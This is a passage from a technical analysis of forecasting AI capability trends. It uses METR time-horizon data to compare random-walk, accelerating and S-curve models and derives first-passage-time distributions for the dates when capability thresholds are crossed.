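| GPT-4, March to November 2023 versions | 0.65 | +0.04 | −1.78 | 3.16 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 (November) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.30 | +4.06 | +0.41 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 | 0.14 | +1.01 | +0.62 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| o3 to Claude Opus 4 | 0.10 | −0.26 | −0.54 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
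| Claude Opus 4 to GPT-5 | 0.21 | +1.08 | +0.49 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.30 | +0.58 | −0.26 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| Total | 2.70 | | | 4.31 | 2.74 |

Noise accounts for 2.74 of the total 4.31. Dividing the remaining 1.57 by 2.70 years gives a σ² of 0.58, or a volatility of about 0.8.

That estimate depends heavily on the first row, which contributes nearly three-quarters of the squared total. The row compares two versions of GPT-4 that were released almost eight months apart and have practically the same horizon. The later version was cheaper, so the lack of progress may reflect OpenAI's decision to cut costs rather than a pause in what it could build. In the four rows that cover 2025, the squares add up to 0.98, but noise alone should have produced 1.61, so the formula gives a negative σ², which is impossible. The signs in those rows also alternate, as they would if the readings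 were scattered around a fixed line.

The noise column is too large, though, because METR tests every system on the same tasks. An error that raises every horizon by the same factor widens each interval but cancels when one reading is subtracted from another. METR says that comparisons between systems are slightly more precise than the separate intervals suggest, but it gives no figure for the shared part of the error. The next table shows how much the results depend on that shared part. The last column comes from running the Kalman filter on the same seven readings with the drift fixed at 2.8.

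| Share of error variance common to all systems | Volatility from the simple check | Volatility with the highest likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0 |
| Half | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| All | 1.3 | 1.4 |

The two methods disagree because the likelihood gives more weight to the short gaps between readings in 2025, when the readings moved less than independent noise would predict. If half of the error variance is shared, a standard test at the 5% level does not reject any volatility between 0 and 2. METR's data are therefore compatible with the value of 1 used so far, and also with 0, which means no accumulating shocks. The 2.2 suggested by fast-improving technologies is near the upper end of the compatible range.

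More data would narrow this range slowly. Even with perfect readings and a known drift, the standard error of a volatility estimated from n changes is about σ/√(2n), which is 29% of σ for six changes. Reducing it to 10% would take 50 changes.

### Which systems enter the series

Trend charts often include only the systems that set a record when they came out, and a system is more likely to set a record when measurement error raises its score. If three companies release equally capable systems, and each reading has an independent error of half a doubling, the best of the three readings will be 0.4 doublings too high on average. This affects the estimated drift less than the level, because earlier records are inflated as well. But the errors have grown as systems approach the limits of the tests, so the newest records are probably the most inflated, which makes the estimated drift somewhat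 too high.

Keeping only records also makes progress look too smooth. Claude Opus 4 was not a record, because its horizon was shorter than o3's. Leaving it out lowers the squared total for 2025 from 0.98 to 0.45. If all the error is shared, the estimated volatility for that year would fall from 1.1 to 0.8.

Public benchmark data also omit systems that companies use internally but have not released. According to Mowshowitz, including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up in the company's capability index from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times. If developers keep their best systems private for longer than they used to, a public series will understate the recent drift.

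Irregular release dates have little effect on estimates of the drift, but they limit how much we can learn about volatility from a series. With a volatility of 1 and independent errors of half a doubling, two readings must be six months apart before progress adds as much variance to the difference between them as measurement error does. With errors of a full doubling, they must be two years apart. Twenty releases in one year would therefore add much less information about volatility than one might expect from their number.

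Release timing also introduces errors. If a company holds a system back for three months, the system's reading will be 0.7 doublings too low for its release date. A model that ignores such delays will attribute part of this gap to process noise and overestimate the volatility. But if a company waits until it has an improvement worth announcing, the gains between releases will vary less than the underlying progress did, and the model will underestimate the volatility.

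Repeated runs of one system on the same task also provide less information than their number suggests. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if runs were independent, about 60% of these sets of runs would be all passes or all failures, but 83% are. A fit that treats every run as independent evidence will underestimate the measurement noise and overestimate the volatility. METR avoids most of this problem in its intervals because it resamples whole tasks as well as runs.

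### Why the longest horizons are uncertain

Long tasks are scarce in METR's 1.1 task set, and none takes a person over 30 hours, so a few tasks can change the result for a leading system. The prompts and solutions of about 15% of the tasks are public. When METR left these out, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, or by three-quarters of a doubling. Most of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done especially well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly reflects noise from the small set of tasks, which can push an estimate up or down.

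The human completion times used for the scale are also uncertain. METR compared repeated attempts at the same tasks and found that 80% of individual times lie within a factor of about three of the true length, or a factor of four when a researcher estimates the time instead. The largest of many noisy values are usually too large, so most of the longest tasks are probably shorter than their labels. This inflates the horizons of the strongest systems.

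To estimate the size of this effect, METR added noise to the human times, measured how much the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to times without noise. The horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, while those of systems older than Opus 4.5 hardly changed. In a random-walk forecast based on three years of data, an overestimate of that size in the last horizon would raise the estimated drift by about 0.2 doublings a year. METR stresses that the method is very uncertain and that it cannot rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

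Accounting for failed human attempts moves the estimates in the opposite direction. METR averages times only over people who succeeded, although someone who gives up after ten hours provides some evidence that the task takes longer than that. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took these failures into account, which raised horizons by 28–47%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals for horizons by 14%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying every system's horizon by the same factor does not change the slope.

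METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for easy ones, the best systems have longer horizons than METR reports, and the true drift is higher. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more data from METR.

The shape of the success curve matters most for systems that pass nearly every task. AI systems occasionally fail very easy tasks, and METR's curve can fit these failures only by becoming flatter. With no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the curve at the long end, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR demonstrated this by refitting the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

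The mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 worked in a similar way. The fitting procedure penalised steep curves, so all the curves were slightly too flat. This lengthened the 50% horizons of strong systems and shortened those of weak ones, which made the trend too steep. Reasonable alternatives to the current curve reduce the horizons of recent systems by up to 35%, but the results generally stay within METR's intervals. METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty.

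The ECI has a related problem at its upper end. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because almost every system scores near zero on them. The first system to do well on such a benchmark may then seem more capable than it is until more systems have taken it. Recent gains in the ECI could therefore shrink later, even if no system's benchmark scores change.

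### Joining one version of a test to the next

For its 1.1 revision, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. It also moved its tests to Inspect, an open-source testing system from the UK AI Security Institute. The revision made the estimates for the most capable systems more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. The revision also lowered the estimates for older systems and raised them for newer ones, so the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. This raises the drift from 2.2 doublings a year to 2.8, even though the AI systems did not change. METR believes the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

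The testing software made less difference. On the new tasks, o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes under the old software and 119 under Inspect. On the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes under Inspect and o3's fell from 94 to 78, but these differences partly reflect random variation between runs.

A modeller who used the old version up to one date and the new version afterwards would introduce a false jump. GPT-5's result is 55% higher, or 0.63 doublings, on the new version. A random-walk model would treat the jump as a permanent shock, which would raise both the estimated volatility and the estimated drift. Measuring the same systems on both versions would let the modeller estimate the conversion and correct for the jump, but Costa's audit found that the seven systems available for this are too few. They would reliably reveal a stretch of about 25% in the scale,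 but detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 systems.

The conversion can also depend on how a modeller expresses the scores. Costa compared six systems on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. A one-unit gain on MMLU corresponds to a gain of 0.98 units on MMLU-Pro if scores are converted to log-odds, as in item response models, but 1.98 units if they are converted to plain logarithms.

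The audit also found that the missing data follow a pattern. Training compute estimates are missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems in Costa's sample, including every one from 2026, while none of the 35 open-weight systems has a METR horizon. The few systems with both a compute estimate and a METR horizon are not a random sample, so in a model that uses compute to explain progress, a change in what companies disclose could look like a change in AI. Much of the remaining data comes from METR's programme, which leaves the evidence about as diverse as if it came from 1.85 equally large sources. Costa concludes that anyone forecasting a date should state which version of a test they use, how they link it to earlier versions, and how far their sources depend on each other.

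METR's own series has since reached its limit and moved to new tasks. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned about readings above 16 hours. In November Kinniment and colleagues published results from an extended suite, under a title that describes AI capabilities as "getting harder to measure". That update's working-week horizon, which Faisal attributes to systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is well above the old limit.

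Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite includes more open-ended tasks and much longer ones, whose human completion times are estimates. METR also asked AI systems to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Automatic scoring misses failures of this kind even in software. METR's *Notes* lists a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would reject about half of the recent AI solutions that pass the automated checks of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. If that share stays constant, automatic scoring overstates the level of capability but not the drift. If systems improve faster at passing checks than at the work itself, it overstates both.

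## Exponential, accelerating or flattening: what the data can tell apart

The volatility estimates from METR's readings are based on a constant drift of 2.8 doublings a year. If the drift has risen since 2023, part of the estimated volatility comes from that rise and not from random shocks. The time horizon grows exponentially if the drift is constant, grows superexponentially if the drift rises, and levels off if the drift falls to zero. In 2026 researchers argued for each of these shapes, mostly from the same METR data.

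### Eight curves scored on later data

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared curves on four capability measures. They were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which systems write code for classification problems. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure:

| Curve | Value of the measure after t years | Drift |
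|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | constant |
| Separate lines | one line for reasoning systems, one for the rest | constant within each group |
| Line with an optional bend | a fitted break point | may change once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | rises more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | rises at a pace set by p |
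| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | rises faster and faster |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at t₀ |

A curve with more constants usually fits past data better, whether or not it forecasts well, so Epoch AI scored the curves on readings left out of the fit. It first fitted each curve to data up to a cut-off of January 2024 for time horizons and June 2024 for the ECI, then measured the curve's error on later readings. It added one reading, refitted the curve and measured the error again, repeating this through the rest of the series. The main score was the root mean squared error over the six months after each cut-off, a period Epoch AI chose in advance.

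Fitting separate lines to reasoning systems and other systems gave the best forecasts for the ECI, time horizons and mathematics. On these measures, reasoning systems started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML V2, a single line gave the best forecasts, and there was no sign of acceleration. The main conclusions were the same whether Epoch AI used only record-setting systems, the main releases of three companies, or daily values of the best score so far.

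This is good evidence that a single line fitted to data from 2023 onwards forecasts badly, but weaker evidence about which curve should replace it. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well as the separate lines, and Epoch AI concludes that it cannot determine a growth rate. The separate lines also benefit from hindsight, because reasoning systems did not exist at the earliest cut-offs. None of the eight curves levels off, and Epoch AI restricted the smooth curves so that their drift could not fall, so the study tested for acceleration but not for an approaching ceiling.

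The acceleration may also be narrower than its appearance in three of the four measures suggests. Those three mainly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can train systems by trial and error because a computer can check the answers. WeirdML V2, the fourth, allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. But its data include only about a year of systems from before reasoning models, so a change in trend would be hard to detect.

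### Similar fits, different dates

Over longer periods, the choice of curve matters much more. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) fitted an item response model to METR's results and let ability follow one of four shapes: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law or an S-curve with a ceiling. It estimated task difficulty, ability and trend together by Bayesian methods, which combine the data with prior assumptions. All four shapes fitted about equally well, but they gave very different dates for reaching long time horizons:

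| Shape | One-month horizon: mean date (95% interval) | 125-year horizon: mean date (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
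| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

The two thresholds are 10.6 doublings apart. The straight line takes 46 months to cover that distance and the quadratic takes 25, so the gap between their forecast dates grows from 10 months at the first threshold to 31 months at the second.

Each interval assumes that its shape is correct. A forecaster who cannot choose between the shapes needs a range from early 2027 to mid-2029 for when AI systems reach the one-month horizon, plus some probability that they never do. The intervals are also too narrow because the analysis treats the human completion times as exact.

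The analysis also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimated date stayed close to the prior assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it. The power law could fit either acceleration or slowdown, and the estimated curve accelerates. This is evidence against a slowdown spread over the whole record, but not against an S-curve that has only just begun to flatten.

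Older data don't settle the question. In a comment on the analysis, a METR researcher guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the whole period since 2019. With the older systems included, the four shapes again scored almost the same, and none of them matched a visible kink in the data. METR ran a similar check by combining its old estimates for the earliest systems with its newer estimates. The doubling time for 2019 to 2025 stayed at 196 days, but the points were slightly farther from a straight line.

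The required success rate can change the date as much as the shape of the trend does. For an 80% success rate, the straight line reaches a task length of one month in February 2029 if the task is of average difficulty for its length, but in October 2030 if it is a randomly chosen task of that length. The second date is later because some tasks are much harder than others of the same length, which lowers the average success rate.

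METR's November 2026 update gives a first comparison with the forecasts. The analysis appears to count a month as about 730 calendar hours, since with a working month of 167 hours its straight line would give a horizon of less than an hour for December 2025, when METR was measuring about five. Based on the dates in the table, the straight line gives roughly 20 hours for November 2026 and the quadratic roughly 40. METR measured about a working week, which matches the quadratic. But the two forecasts differ by only one doubling, about the size of the error in METR's longest readings, and the update used a new set of tasks, so the match is only mild evidence of acceleration.

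### The case for flattening

Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani made the case for an S-curve in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* in February 2026. They used the 15 record-setting systems in METR's data, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, and fitted

horizon = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

where d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. An S-curve rises fastest at its midpoint, which they estimated at 6 June 2025. On this fit, the number of hours added each month had already peaked. METR had also tried an S-curve, but its midpoint was far in the future.

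Ge and colleagues explain recent progress as two overlapping waves. In a second model, they divide ability into the base abilities of a language model and the reasoning that developers later added:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base and reasoning abilities each follow an S-curve over time, and reasoning is zero for systems without it. The estimated midpoints are 21 November 2024 for base abilities and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. When one curve flattens while the other rises, their product can look like a continuing exponential. Ge and colleagues say the data are not enough to predict whether another breakthrough will follow.

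They also prove that the product of several evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially before the first midpoint, more and more slowly between the first and last midpoints, and then levels off. An S-curve's percentage growth rate is highest at the start and only falls, so the same is true of a product of S-curves. The theorem's model therefore cannot produce the acceleration that Epoch AI found. The fitted model can, because it adds 1 to the reasoning term, so reasoning contributes little at first.

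The single S-curve fitted best, with a mean squared error of 27, against 204 for the two-part model and 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair, because they scored every curve on the data used to fit it and because METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons.

The second problem is serious because the score depends almost entirely on the last few systems and hardly at all on the years of exponential growth before them. Missing GPT-2's two-second horizon by a factor of 100 is an error of 3.3 minutes, while missing o3's 110 minutes by 10% is an error of 11 minutes. Squaring the errors makes the second count eleven times as much as the first.

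METR responds to suggestions of an S-curve by saying that it has seen no evidence of growth slowing down. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that progress was not clearly slower than exponential in any of the areas covered by nine existing benchmarks, though it predates the supposed slowdown.

Later readings provide a better test, because an S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. On METR's original tasks, o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had 138 minutes in August. The fitted curve must therefore have been at about two hours at its June midpoint, which puts its ceiling at about four hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as the paper, and METR puts its horizon at 12 hours. Some of the excess comes from METR's new task set, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and would raise the ceiling to about six hours. Leaving out the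 public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to a little over seven hours. The working-week horizon of November 2026 is more than six times the adjusted ceiling.

The two-part model is harder to rule out because it stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 before flattening. By then, both parts are past their midpoints, so each can at most double and the horizon can at most quadruple. If o3's 110 minutes had grown at METR's original doubling time of 207 days, the horizon would have been about eight hours on that date, so the ceiling is at most 32 hours. The November reading is above this ceiling too, but not by enough to be decisive on a new set of tasks.

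These readings are evidence against the ceilings that Ge and colleagues estimated, but a higher ceiling remains possible. They had presented continued exponential growth as plausible and said they aimed to show how fragile such forecasts are. A later version of the paper, for the machine-learning conference ICML, has the firmer title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, also model AI as a series of waves, but they add the S-curves instead of multiplying them:

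L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

Each wave i has a ceiling aᵢ, a midpoint mᵢ and a duration set by wᵢ. The paper concludes that the current wave was moving fastest around 2024 and will fade around 2035 to 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough. But it fits the model mainly to running totals of well-known AI systems and research papers, which measure activity in the field. AI could keep improving at the same rate while researchers published fewer papers, so the fit provides little evidence about capability.

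### How a ceiling changes the model

To see why METR distrusts fitted ceilings, take an S-curve with ceiling K, midpoint m and early growth rate g:

H(t) = K / (1 + e^(−g(t − m)))

Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so H nearly equals K·e^(g(t − m)), an ordinary exponential. The ratio of the S-curve to that exponential is exactly 1 − H/K. The table gives the gap between the two curves in doublings.

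| Share of the ceiling reached | Gap below the exponential (doublings) | Growth rate compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 99% |
| 10% | 0.15 | 90% |
| 25% | 0.42 | 75% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 50% |
| 90% | 3.3 | 10% |

If a typical reading has an error of half a doubling, the gap between the exponential and flattening curves is smaller than that error until the horizon reaches 29% of its ceiling. With an early drift of 2.8 doublings a year, the horizon reaches that level only about five months before the midpoint. A long series of readings could reveal the slowdown somewhat earlier.

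Early data also barely constrain the height of the ceiling. For a given growth rate g, the ceiling K and midpoint m affect the early curve only through K·e^(−gm), so doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later leaves the early curve unchanged. Small differences in the data can therefore produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

In a stochastic model, a ceiling makes the drift depend on the current level. With X as the base-2 logarithm of the horizon and M as the logarithm of the ceiling, the equation becomes

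dX = μ(1 − 2^(X − M)) dt + σ dW

Far below the ceiling, the bracket is almost 1 and the process is a random walk with drift. The drift is half as large at half the ceiling, zero at the ceiling, and negative above it.

In this model, the effects of shocks fade. Near the ceiling, the drift is about −0.69μ(X − M), so any deviation from M halves every 1/μ years, or every 4.3 months when μ is 2.8. With a volatility of 1, the spread of possible values settles at about half a doubling. In a random walk with the same volatility, the spread reaches two doublings after four years and keeps growing. But the narrower range is justified only if the forecaster knows the ceiling. If the ceiling could be ten times higher or lower, the level at which growth stops is uncertain by 3.3 doublings in either direction.

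The equation also allows positive shocks to push capability above the ceiling for a while, which makes little sense if the ceiling is a physical limit. Multiplying σ by the same bracketed term prevents this, because shocks then shrink to zero as capability approaches the ceiling.

### Bends that arise by chance

A random walk can speed up or slow down for a year or two even if its drift never changes. With a drift of 2.8 doublings a year and a volatility of 1, the expected gain over 18 months is 4.2 doublings, and shocks typically add or subtract 1.2. Suppose they subtract one doubling in the first 18 months and add one in the next 18. A time horizon that starts at one hour then grows by 3.2 doublings to about 9 hours, and by another 5.2 to about 340 hours, so growth appears to speed up by a factor of 1.6. The second gain exceeds the first by at least two doublings in about one path in eight,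 and falls short of it by at least two in as many.

Standard tests for a change in trend are misleading here. Suppose an analyst has thirteen quarterly readings from this random walk, without measurement noise, and fits a separate line to each half. The two slopes typically differ by 1.2 doublings a year, but the usual regression formula gives a standard error of only about 0.4. A test at the 5% level would therefore falsely indicate a change of trend in nearly half of such records. Searching for the most likely break date would produce even more false alarms.

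Epoch AI's comparison doesn't include a random walk among its eight curves, although random walks did better than fitted lines in Farmer and Lafond's backtest. We therefore don't know whether separate lines for reasoning systems would forecast better than a random walk with constant drift.

Whether a speed-up is good evidence of acceleration depends partly on volatility. Suppose growth rises from 1.6 doublings a year in the first half of a three-year record to 4 in the second. In a random walk with constant drift, a speed-up at least this large would almost never happen at a volatility of 0.5, but would happen in about one record in 50 at a volatility of 1 and one in six at 2.2. METR's data are compatible with all three values.

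The acceleration is less likely to be chance because it coincides with the arrival of reasoning systems, a change in how developers build AI that we can date without looking at the scores. The agreement between three measures is weaker evidence than it seems, because they cover many of the same systems.

A bend in the trend can also come from the tasks. Between 2 and 30 minutes, for example, difficulty for AI hardly rises with task length. Nguyen and Fithian accept the exponential rise in METR's data but warn that longer tasks may contain more such ranges, or ranges where difficulty rises steeply and horizons would stall. This matters for METR's newest measurements because they depend on tasks longer than any in the old set.

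### How long it takes to detect acceleration

Li and colleagues calculate how much data an observer needs to detect acceleration when improvements arrive at random times. The observer sees the waits between improvements and has to decide whether the arrival rate is constant (steady growth) or is multiplied by e^ℓ with each improvement (acceleration). Here ℓ = ε·ln(1 + h), where h is the size of each improvement. With ε at 0.39, ℓ is 0.27 for doublings and 0.019 for improvements of 5%.

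After k improvements, the hypotheses differ by kℓ in the logarithm of the rate. If ℓ is small, the next wait adds about (kℓ)²/2 to the expected log-likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the data favour the true hypothesis over the other. Adding this up over n waits gives about ℓ²n³/6. The variance of the ratio is about ℓ²n³/3, so the expected value is ℓn^(3/2)/√12 standard deviations from zero. For an error rate of 5% under either hypothesis, this must equal z = 1.645, the value that a standard bell curve exceeds 5% of the time. Solving for n gives

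n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

The first factor is 3.19, so the observer needs about 8 doublings or about 45 improvements of 5%.

Much of the time to the explosion has passed by then. Each improvement multiplies the expected time left by e^(−ℓ), so the share of the expected time that has passed after n improvements is 1 − e^(−ℓn). This share is 88% after 8 doublings (about 17 of the 19 months) and 58% after 45 improvements of 5% (about 10 of 17 months).

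The formula is approximate, and Li and colleagues also calculated exact numbers for four sizes:

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time until detection | Average time left | 5% and 95% points for time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 9.4 and 10.8 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 4.4 and 6.9 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 0.9 and 2.8 months |
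| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months | 0.1 and 0.6 months |

Small improvements allow earlier detection because the observer sees many more of them.

The calculation makes the observer's task easier than it would be in practice by assuming that the observer knows the initial rate and the exact value of ℓ, and that any acceleration begins with the first improvement. If the initial rate is unknown, Li and colleagues expect the observer to need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though they have not proved this. That would mean 12 doublings, which would take more than 18 of the 19 months, or 71 improvements of 5%, which would take about 12 of the 17 months. If ℓ could be arbitrarily close to zero, no fixed number of improvements would be enough. The calculation also assumes that the observer tests only once. An observer who repeated the test after every improvement would need a stricter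 threshold to avoid false alarms.

In practice, analysts see occasional releases and noisy benchmark scores, not each improvement as it arrives. But they may also have evidence that the calculation leaves out, such as company records of how much research AI systems do and how much faster projects finish as a result. These records could show acceleration before the improvements themselves do.

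## When a threshold is crossed

Many forecasts of AI progress give a date by which systems will reach some level, such as a time horizon of one working month. A rising trend line passes each level once, so it yields a single date. A random path can reach the level early or late, drop below it and come back. The first time it reaches the level is called the first-passage time, and a stochastic model gives a probability distribution for it.

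### Crossing a threshold and being above it

A path that crosses a threshold in March may be below it again in June, so the chance of having crossed by June is larger than the chance of being above it in June. For AI, the crossing usually matters more, because a developer can keep using its best system even if the next one is worse.

Forecasts often give a separate probability for each future date. Multiplying together each month's chance of being below the threshold, to get the chance of no crossing, assumes that the months are independent. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) warns that this assumption is often unrealistic, because high and low values come in runs. In the example worked out below, this method gives a 55% chance of crossing within a year, while the correct figure is 33%.

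### The reflection argument

Let b be the distance to the threshold in doublings. After t years, a random walk with drift μ and volatility σ has gained μt on average, with a standard deviation of σ√t. The chance of being above the threshold at time t is therefore

P(above at t) = Φ((μt − b) / (σ√t))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from the standard bell curve is below x.

The chance of having crossed the threshold by time t is easiest to find when the drift is zero. After a path touches the threshold, it is as likely to go up as down, so half of the paths that touch it by time t end above it. Every path that ends above the threshold must have touched it on the way, so the chance of having crossed by time t is exactly twice the chance of being above at time t.

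With a positive drift, up and down are no longer equally likely, and the reflected paths need a different weight. Molini, Talkner and colleagues (2010), in *First passage time statistics of Brownian motion with purely time dependent drift*, find it with a method that Lord Kelvin devised. Their application is melting snow, where the quantity falls to zero, but the argument is the same for one that rises to b. Imagine a second starting point at 2b, as far above the threshold as the real one is below it. Paths from both points spread out as bell curves with the same drift. Multiply the second curve by e^(2μb/σ²) and subtract it from the first. With this weight the two curves cancel exactly at the threshold at every moment, and what remains below the threshold is the distribution of the paths that have not yet crossed. Adding up that remainder and subtracting it from 1 gives

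P(crossed by t) = Φ((μt − b) / (σ√t)) + e^(2μb/σ²) × Φ(−(μt + b) / (σ√t))

The first term is the chance of being above at time t. The second is the chance of having crossed and fallen back. The rate at which the total rises is the probability density of the first-passage time:

f(t) = b / (σ√(2πt³)) × e^(−(b − μt)² / (2σ²t))

This is the inverse Gaussian distribution. Every path has gained exactly b when it crosses the threshold, and the average gain equals the drift μ times the average crossing time. The average crossing time is therefore b/μ, the same as on a trend line without shocks. *Capacity Scaling Laws for Boundary-Induced Drift-Diffusion Noise Channels* (2026), which models particles drifting towards a receiver, gives the distribution's shape parameter as b²/σ². The variance is the cube of the mean divided by this parameter, or bσ²/μ³.

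*First-passage time of a Brownian motion* (2023) traces the formula to the physicist Erwin Schrödinger in 1915 and proves that some quite different processes have the same distribution of crossing times. So even a long record of crossing dates would not show that capability follows a random walk.

The formula requires constant drift and volatility unless μ and σ² change over time in fixed proportion. Molini and colleagues show that it still holds in that case, because the process only speeds up or slows down. If AI research sped up so that twice as many discoveries of the same kind arrived each year, μ and σ² would both double and the formula would still work. If only the drift rose, a forecaster would have to calculate the crossing times numerically.

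### From 16 hours to one month

METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. The news site The Decoder reported an estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. If the starting point is 16 hours and the threshold is a working month of 167 hours, the distance is log₂(167/16), or 3.4 doublings. With a drift of 2.8 doublings a year and a volatility of 1, the mean crossing time is 3.4/2.8 = 1.2 years, or 14.5 months. The variance is 3.4/2.8³ = 0.15, so the standard deviation is 0.4 years, or 4.7 months.

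The distribution of crossing times is skewed towards late dates. The most likely crossing time is 12.4 months after the start, the median is 13.8 months (May 2027), and 90% of paths cross between 8.2 and 23.3 months (November 2026 to February 2028). The late tail is longer because a path slowed by random setbacks stays below the threshold for longer, which leaves time for more setbacks, while a path sped up by random gains soon crosses.

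The trend line crosses the threshold at 14.5 months. By then, 56% of paths have crossed it at least once, but only 50% are above it because some have fallen back. With higher volatility, the typical first crossing comes even earlier than the trend line's. At a volatility of 2.2, the value suggested by fast-improving technologies, the mean time to first crossing is still 14.5 months, but the median falls to 11.6 months and the most likely time to 7.2 months.

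The expected crossing date is recalculated from each new measurement. METR's November 2026 update put the time horizon of the leading systems at about a working week, 2.1 doublings short of the threshold. The mean wait from that month is 8.8 months, so the expected date moves from May to August 2027, assuming the old and new task sets give comparable results.

### When the drift itself is uncertain

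The calculations so far assume that the forecaster knows the drift. If it is instead estimated from three years of data on a random walk with a volatility of 1, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.58 doublings a year. Averaging the crossing formula over a normal distribution with that standard error hardly changes the median, but it widens the 90% range from 8.2–23.3 months to 7.8–27.4. Most of the extra width is on the late side because the mean wait is b divided by the drift. If the drift is one doubling a year lower than estimated, the mean crossing comes eight months later, but if it is one doubling a year higher, the mean crossing comes less than four months earlier.

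In the extreme case of zero drift, a random walk is certain to reach any threshold eventually, but Molini and colleagues note that the mean and all higher moments of its crossing time are infinite. In the example, the median crossing time would be 25 years, and 26% of paths would still be below the threshold after a century.

The mean wait is infinite whenever the forecaster's probability density is positive at zero drift. For drifts between some small value x and 2x, halving x halves the probability of the range but doubles the wait, so each such range adds about the same amount to the mean. There are infinitely many of these ranges between any positive drift and zero. The explosion times in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* have an infinite mean for a similar reason. With an estimate of 2.8 and a standard error of 0.58, the chance of a drift below zero is less than one in a million,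 so the infinite mean matters in practice only as a reason to report the median.

If the drift is negative, the path may never reach the threshold. Lee and Whitmore (2006) give the chance that it does as e^(−2|μ|b/σ²) in *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis*, a review of models for events such as deaths and equipment failures. They see this as a useful feature, since some patients are cured and some marriages never end in divorce. Suppose AI progress appeared to have slowed, and a forecaster estimated the drift at 1 doubling a year with a standard error of 1. The median wait for a one-month horizon would be just under three years, with a 13% chance that it never came. The forecast needs both numbers, because the wait has no finite average when the horizon may never be reached.

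### Thresholds that are uncertain or moving

The events people care about often lack a threshold as precise as a 167-hour horizon. Nobody knows, for instance, what time horizon an AI system would need to replace a research engineer. If the estimate of the required horizon has a standard deviation of one doubling, that uncertainty adds 1/μ² to the variance of the crossing time and, in the example, raises its standard deviation from 4.7 to 6.4 months.

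The crossing time can be much more uncertain. *On competing risk and degradation processes* draws the threshold from an exponential distribution, so the crossing time is a mixture of inverse Gaussians, one for each possible threshold. If the threshold is 3.4 doublings away on average, the standard deviation of the crossing time is 15 months, slightly longer than the mean. Because the exponential distribution is memoryless, the expected remaining distance would still be 3.4 doublings however far capability rose without the event.

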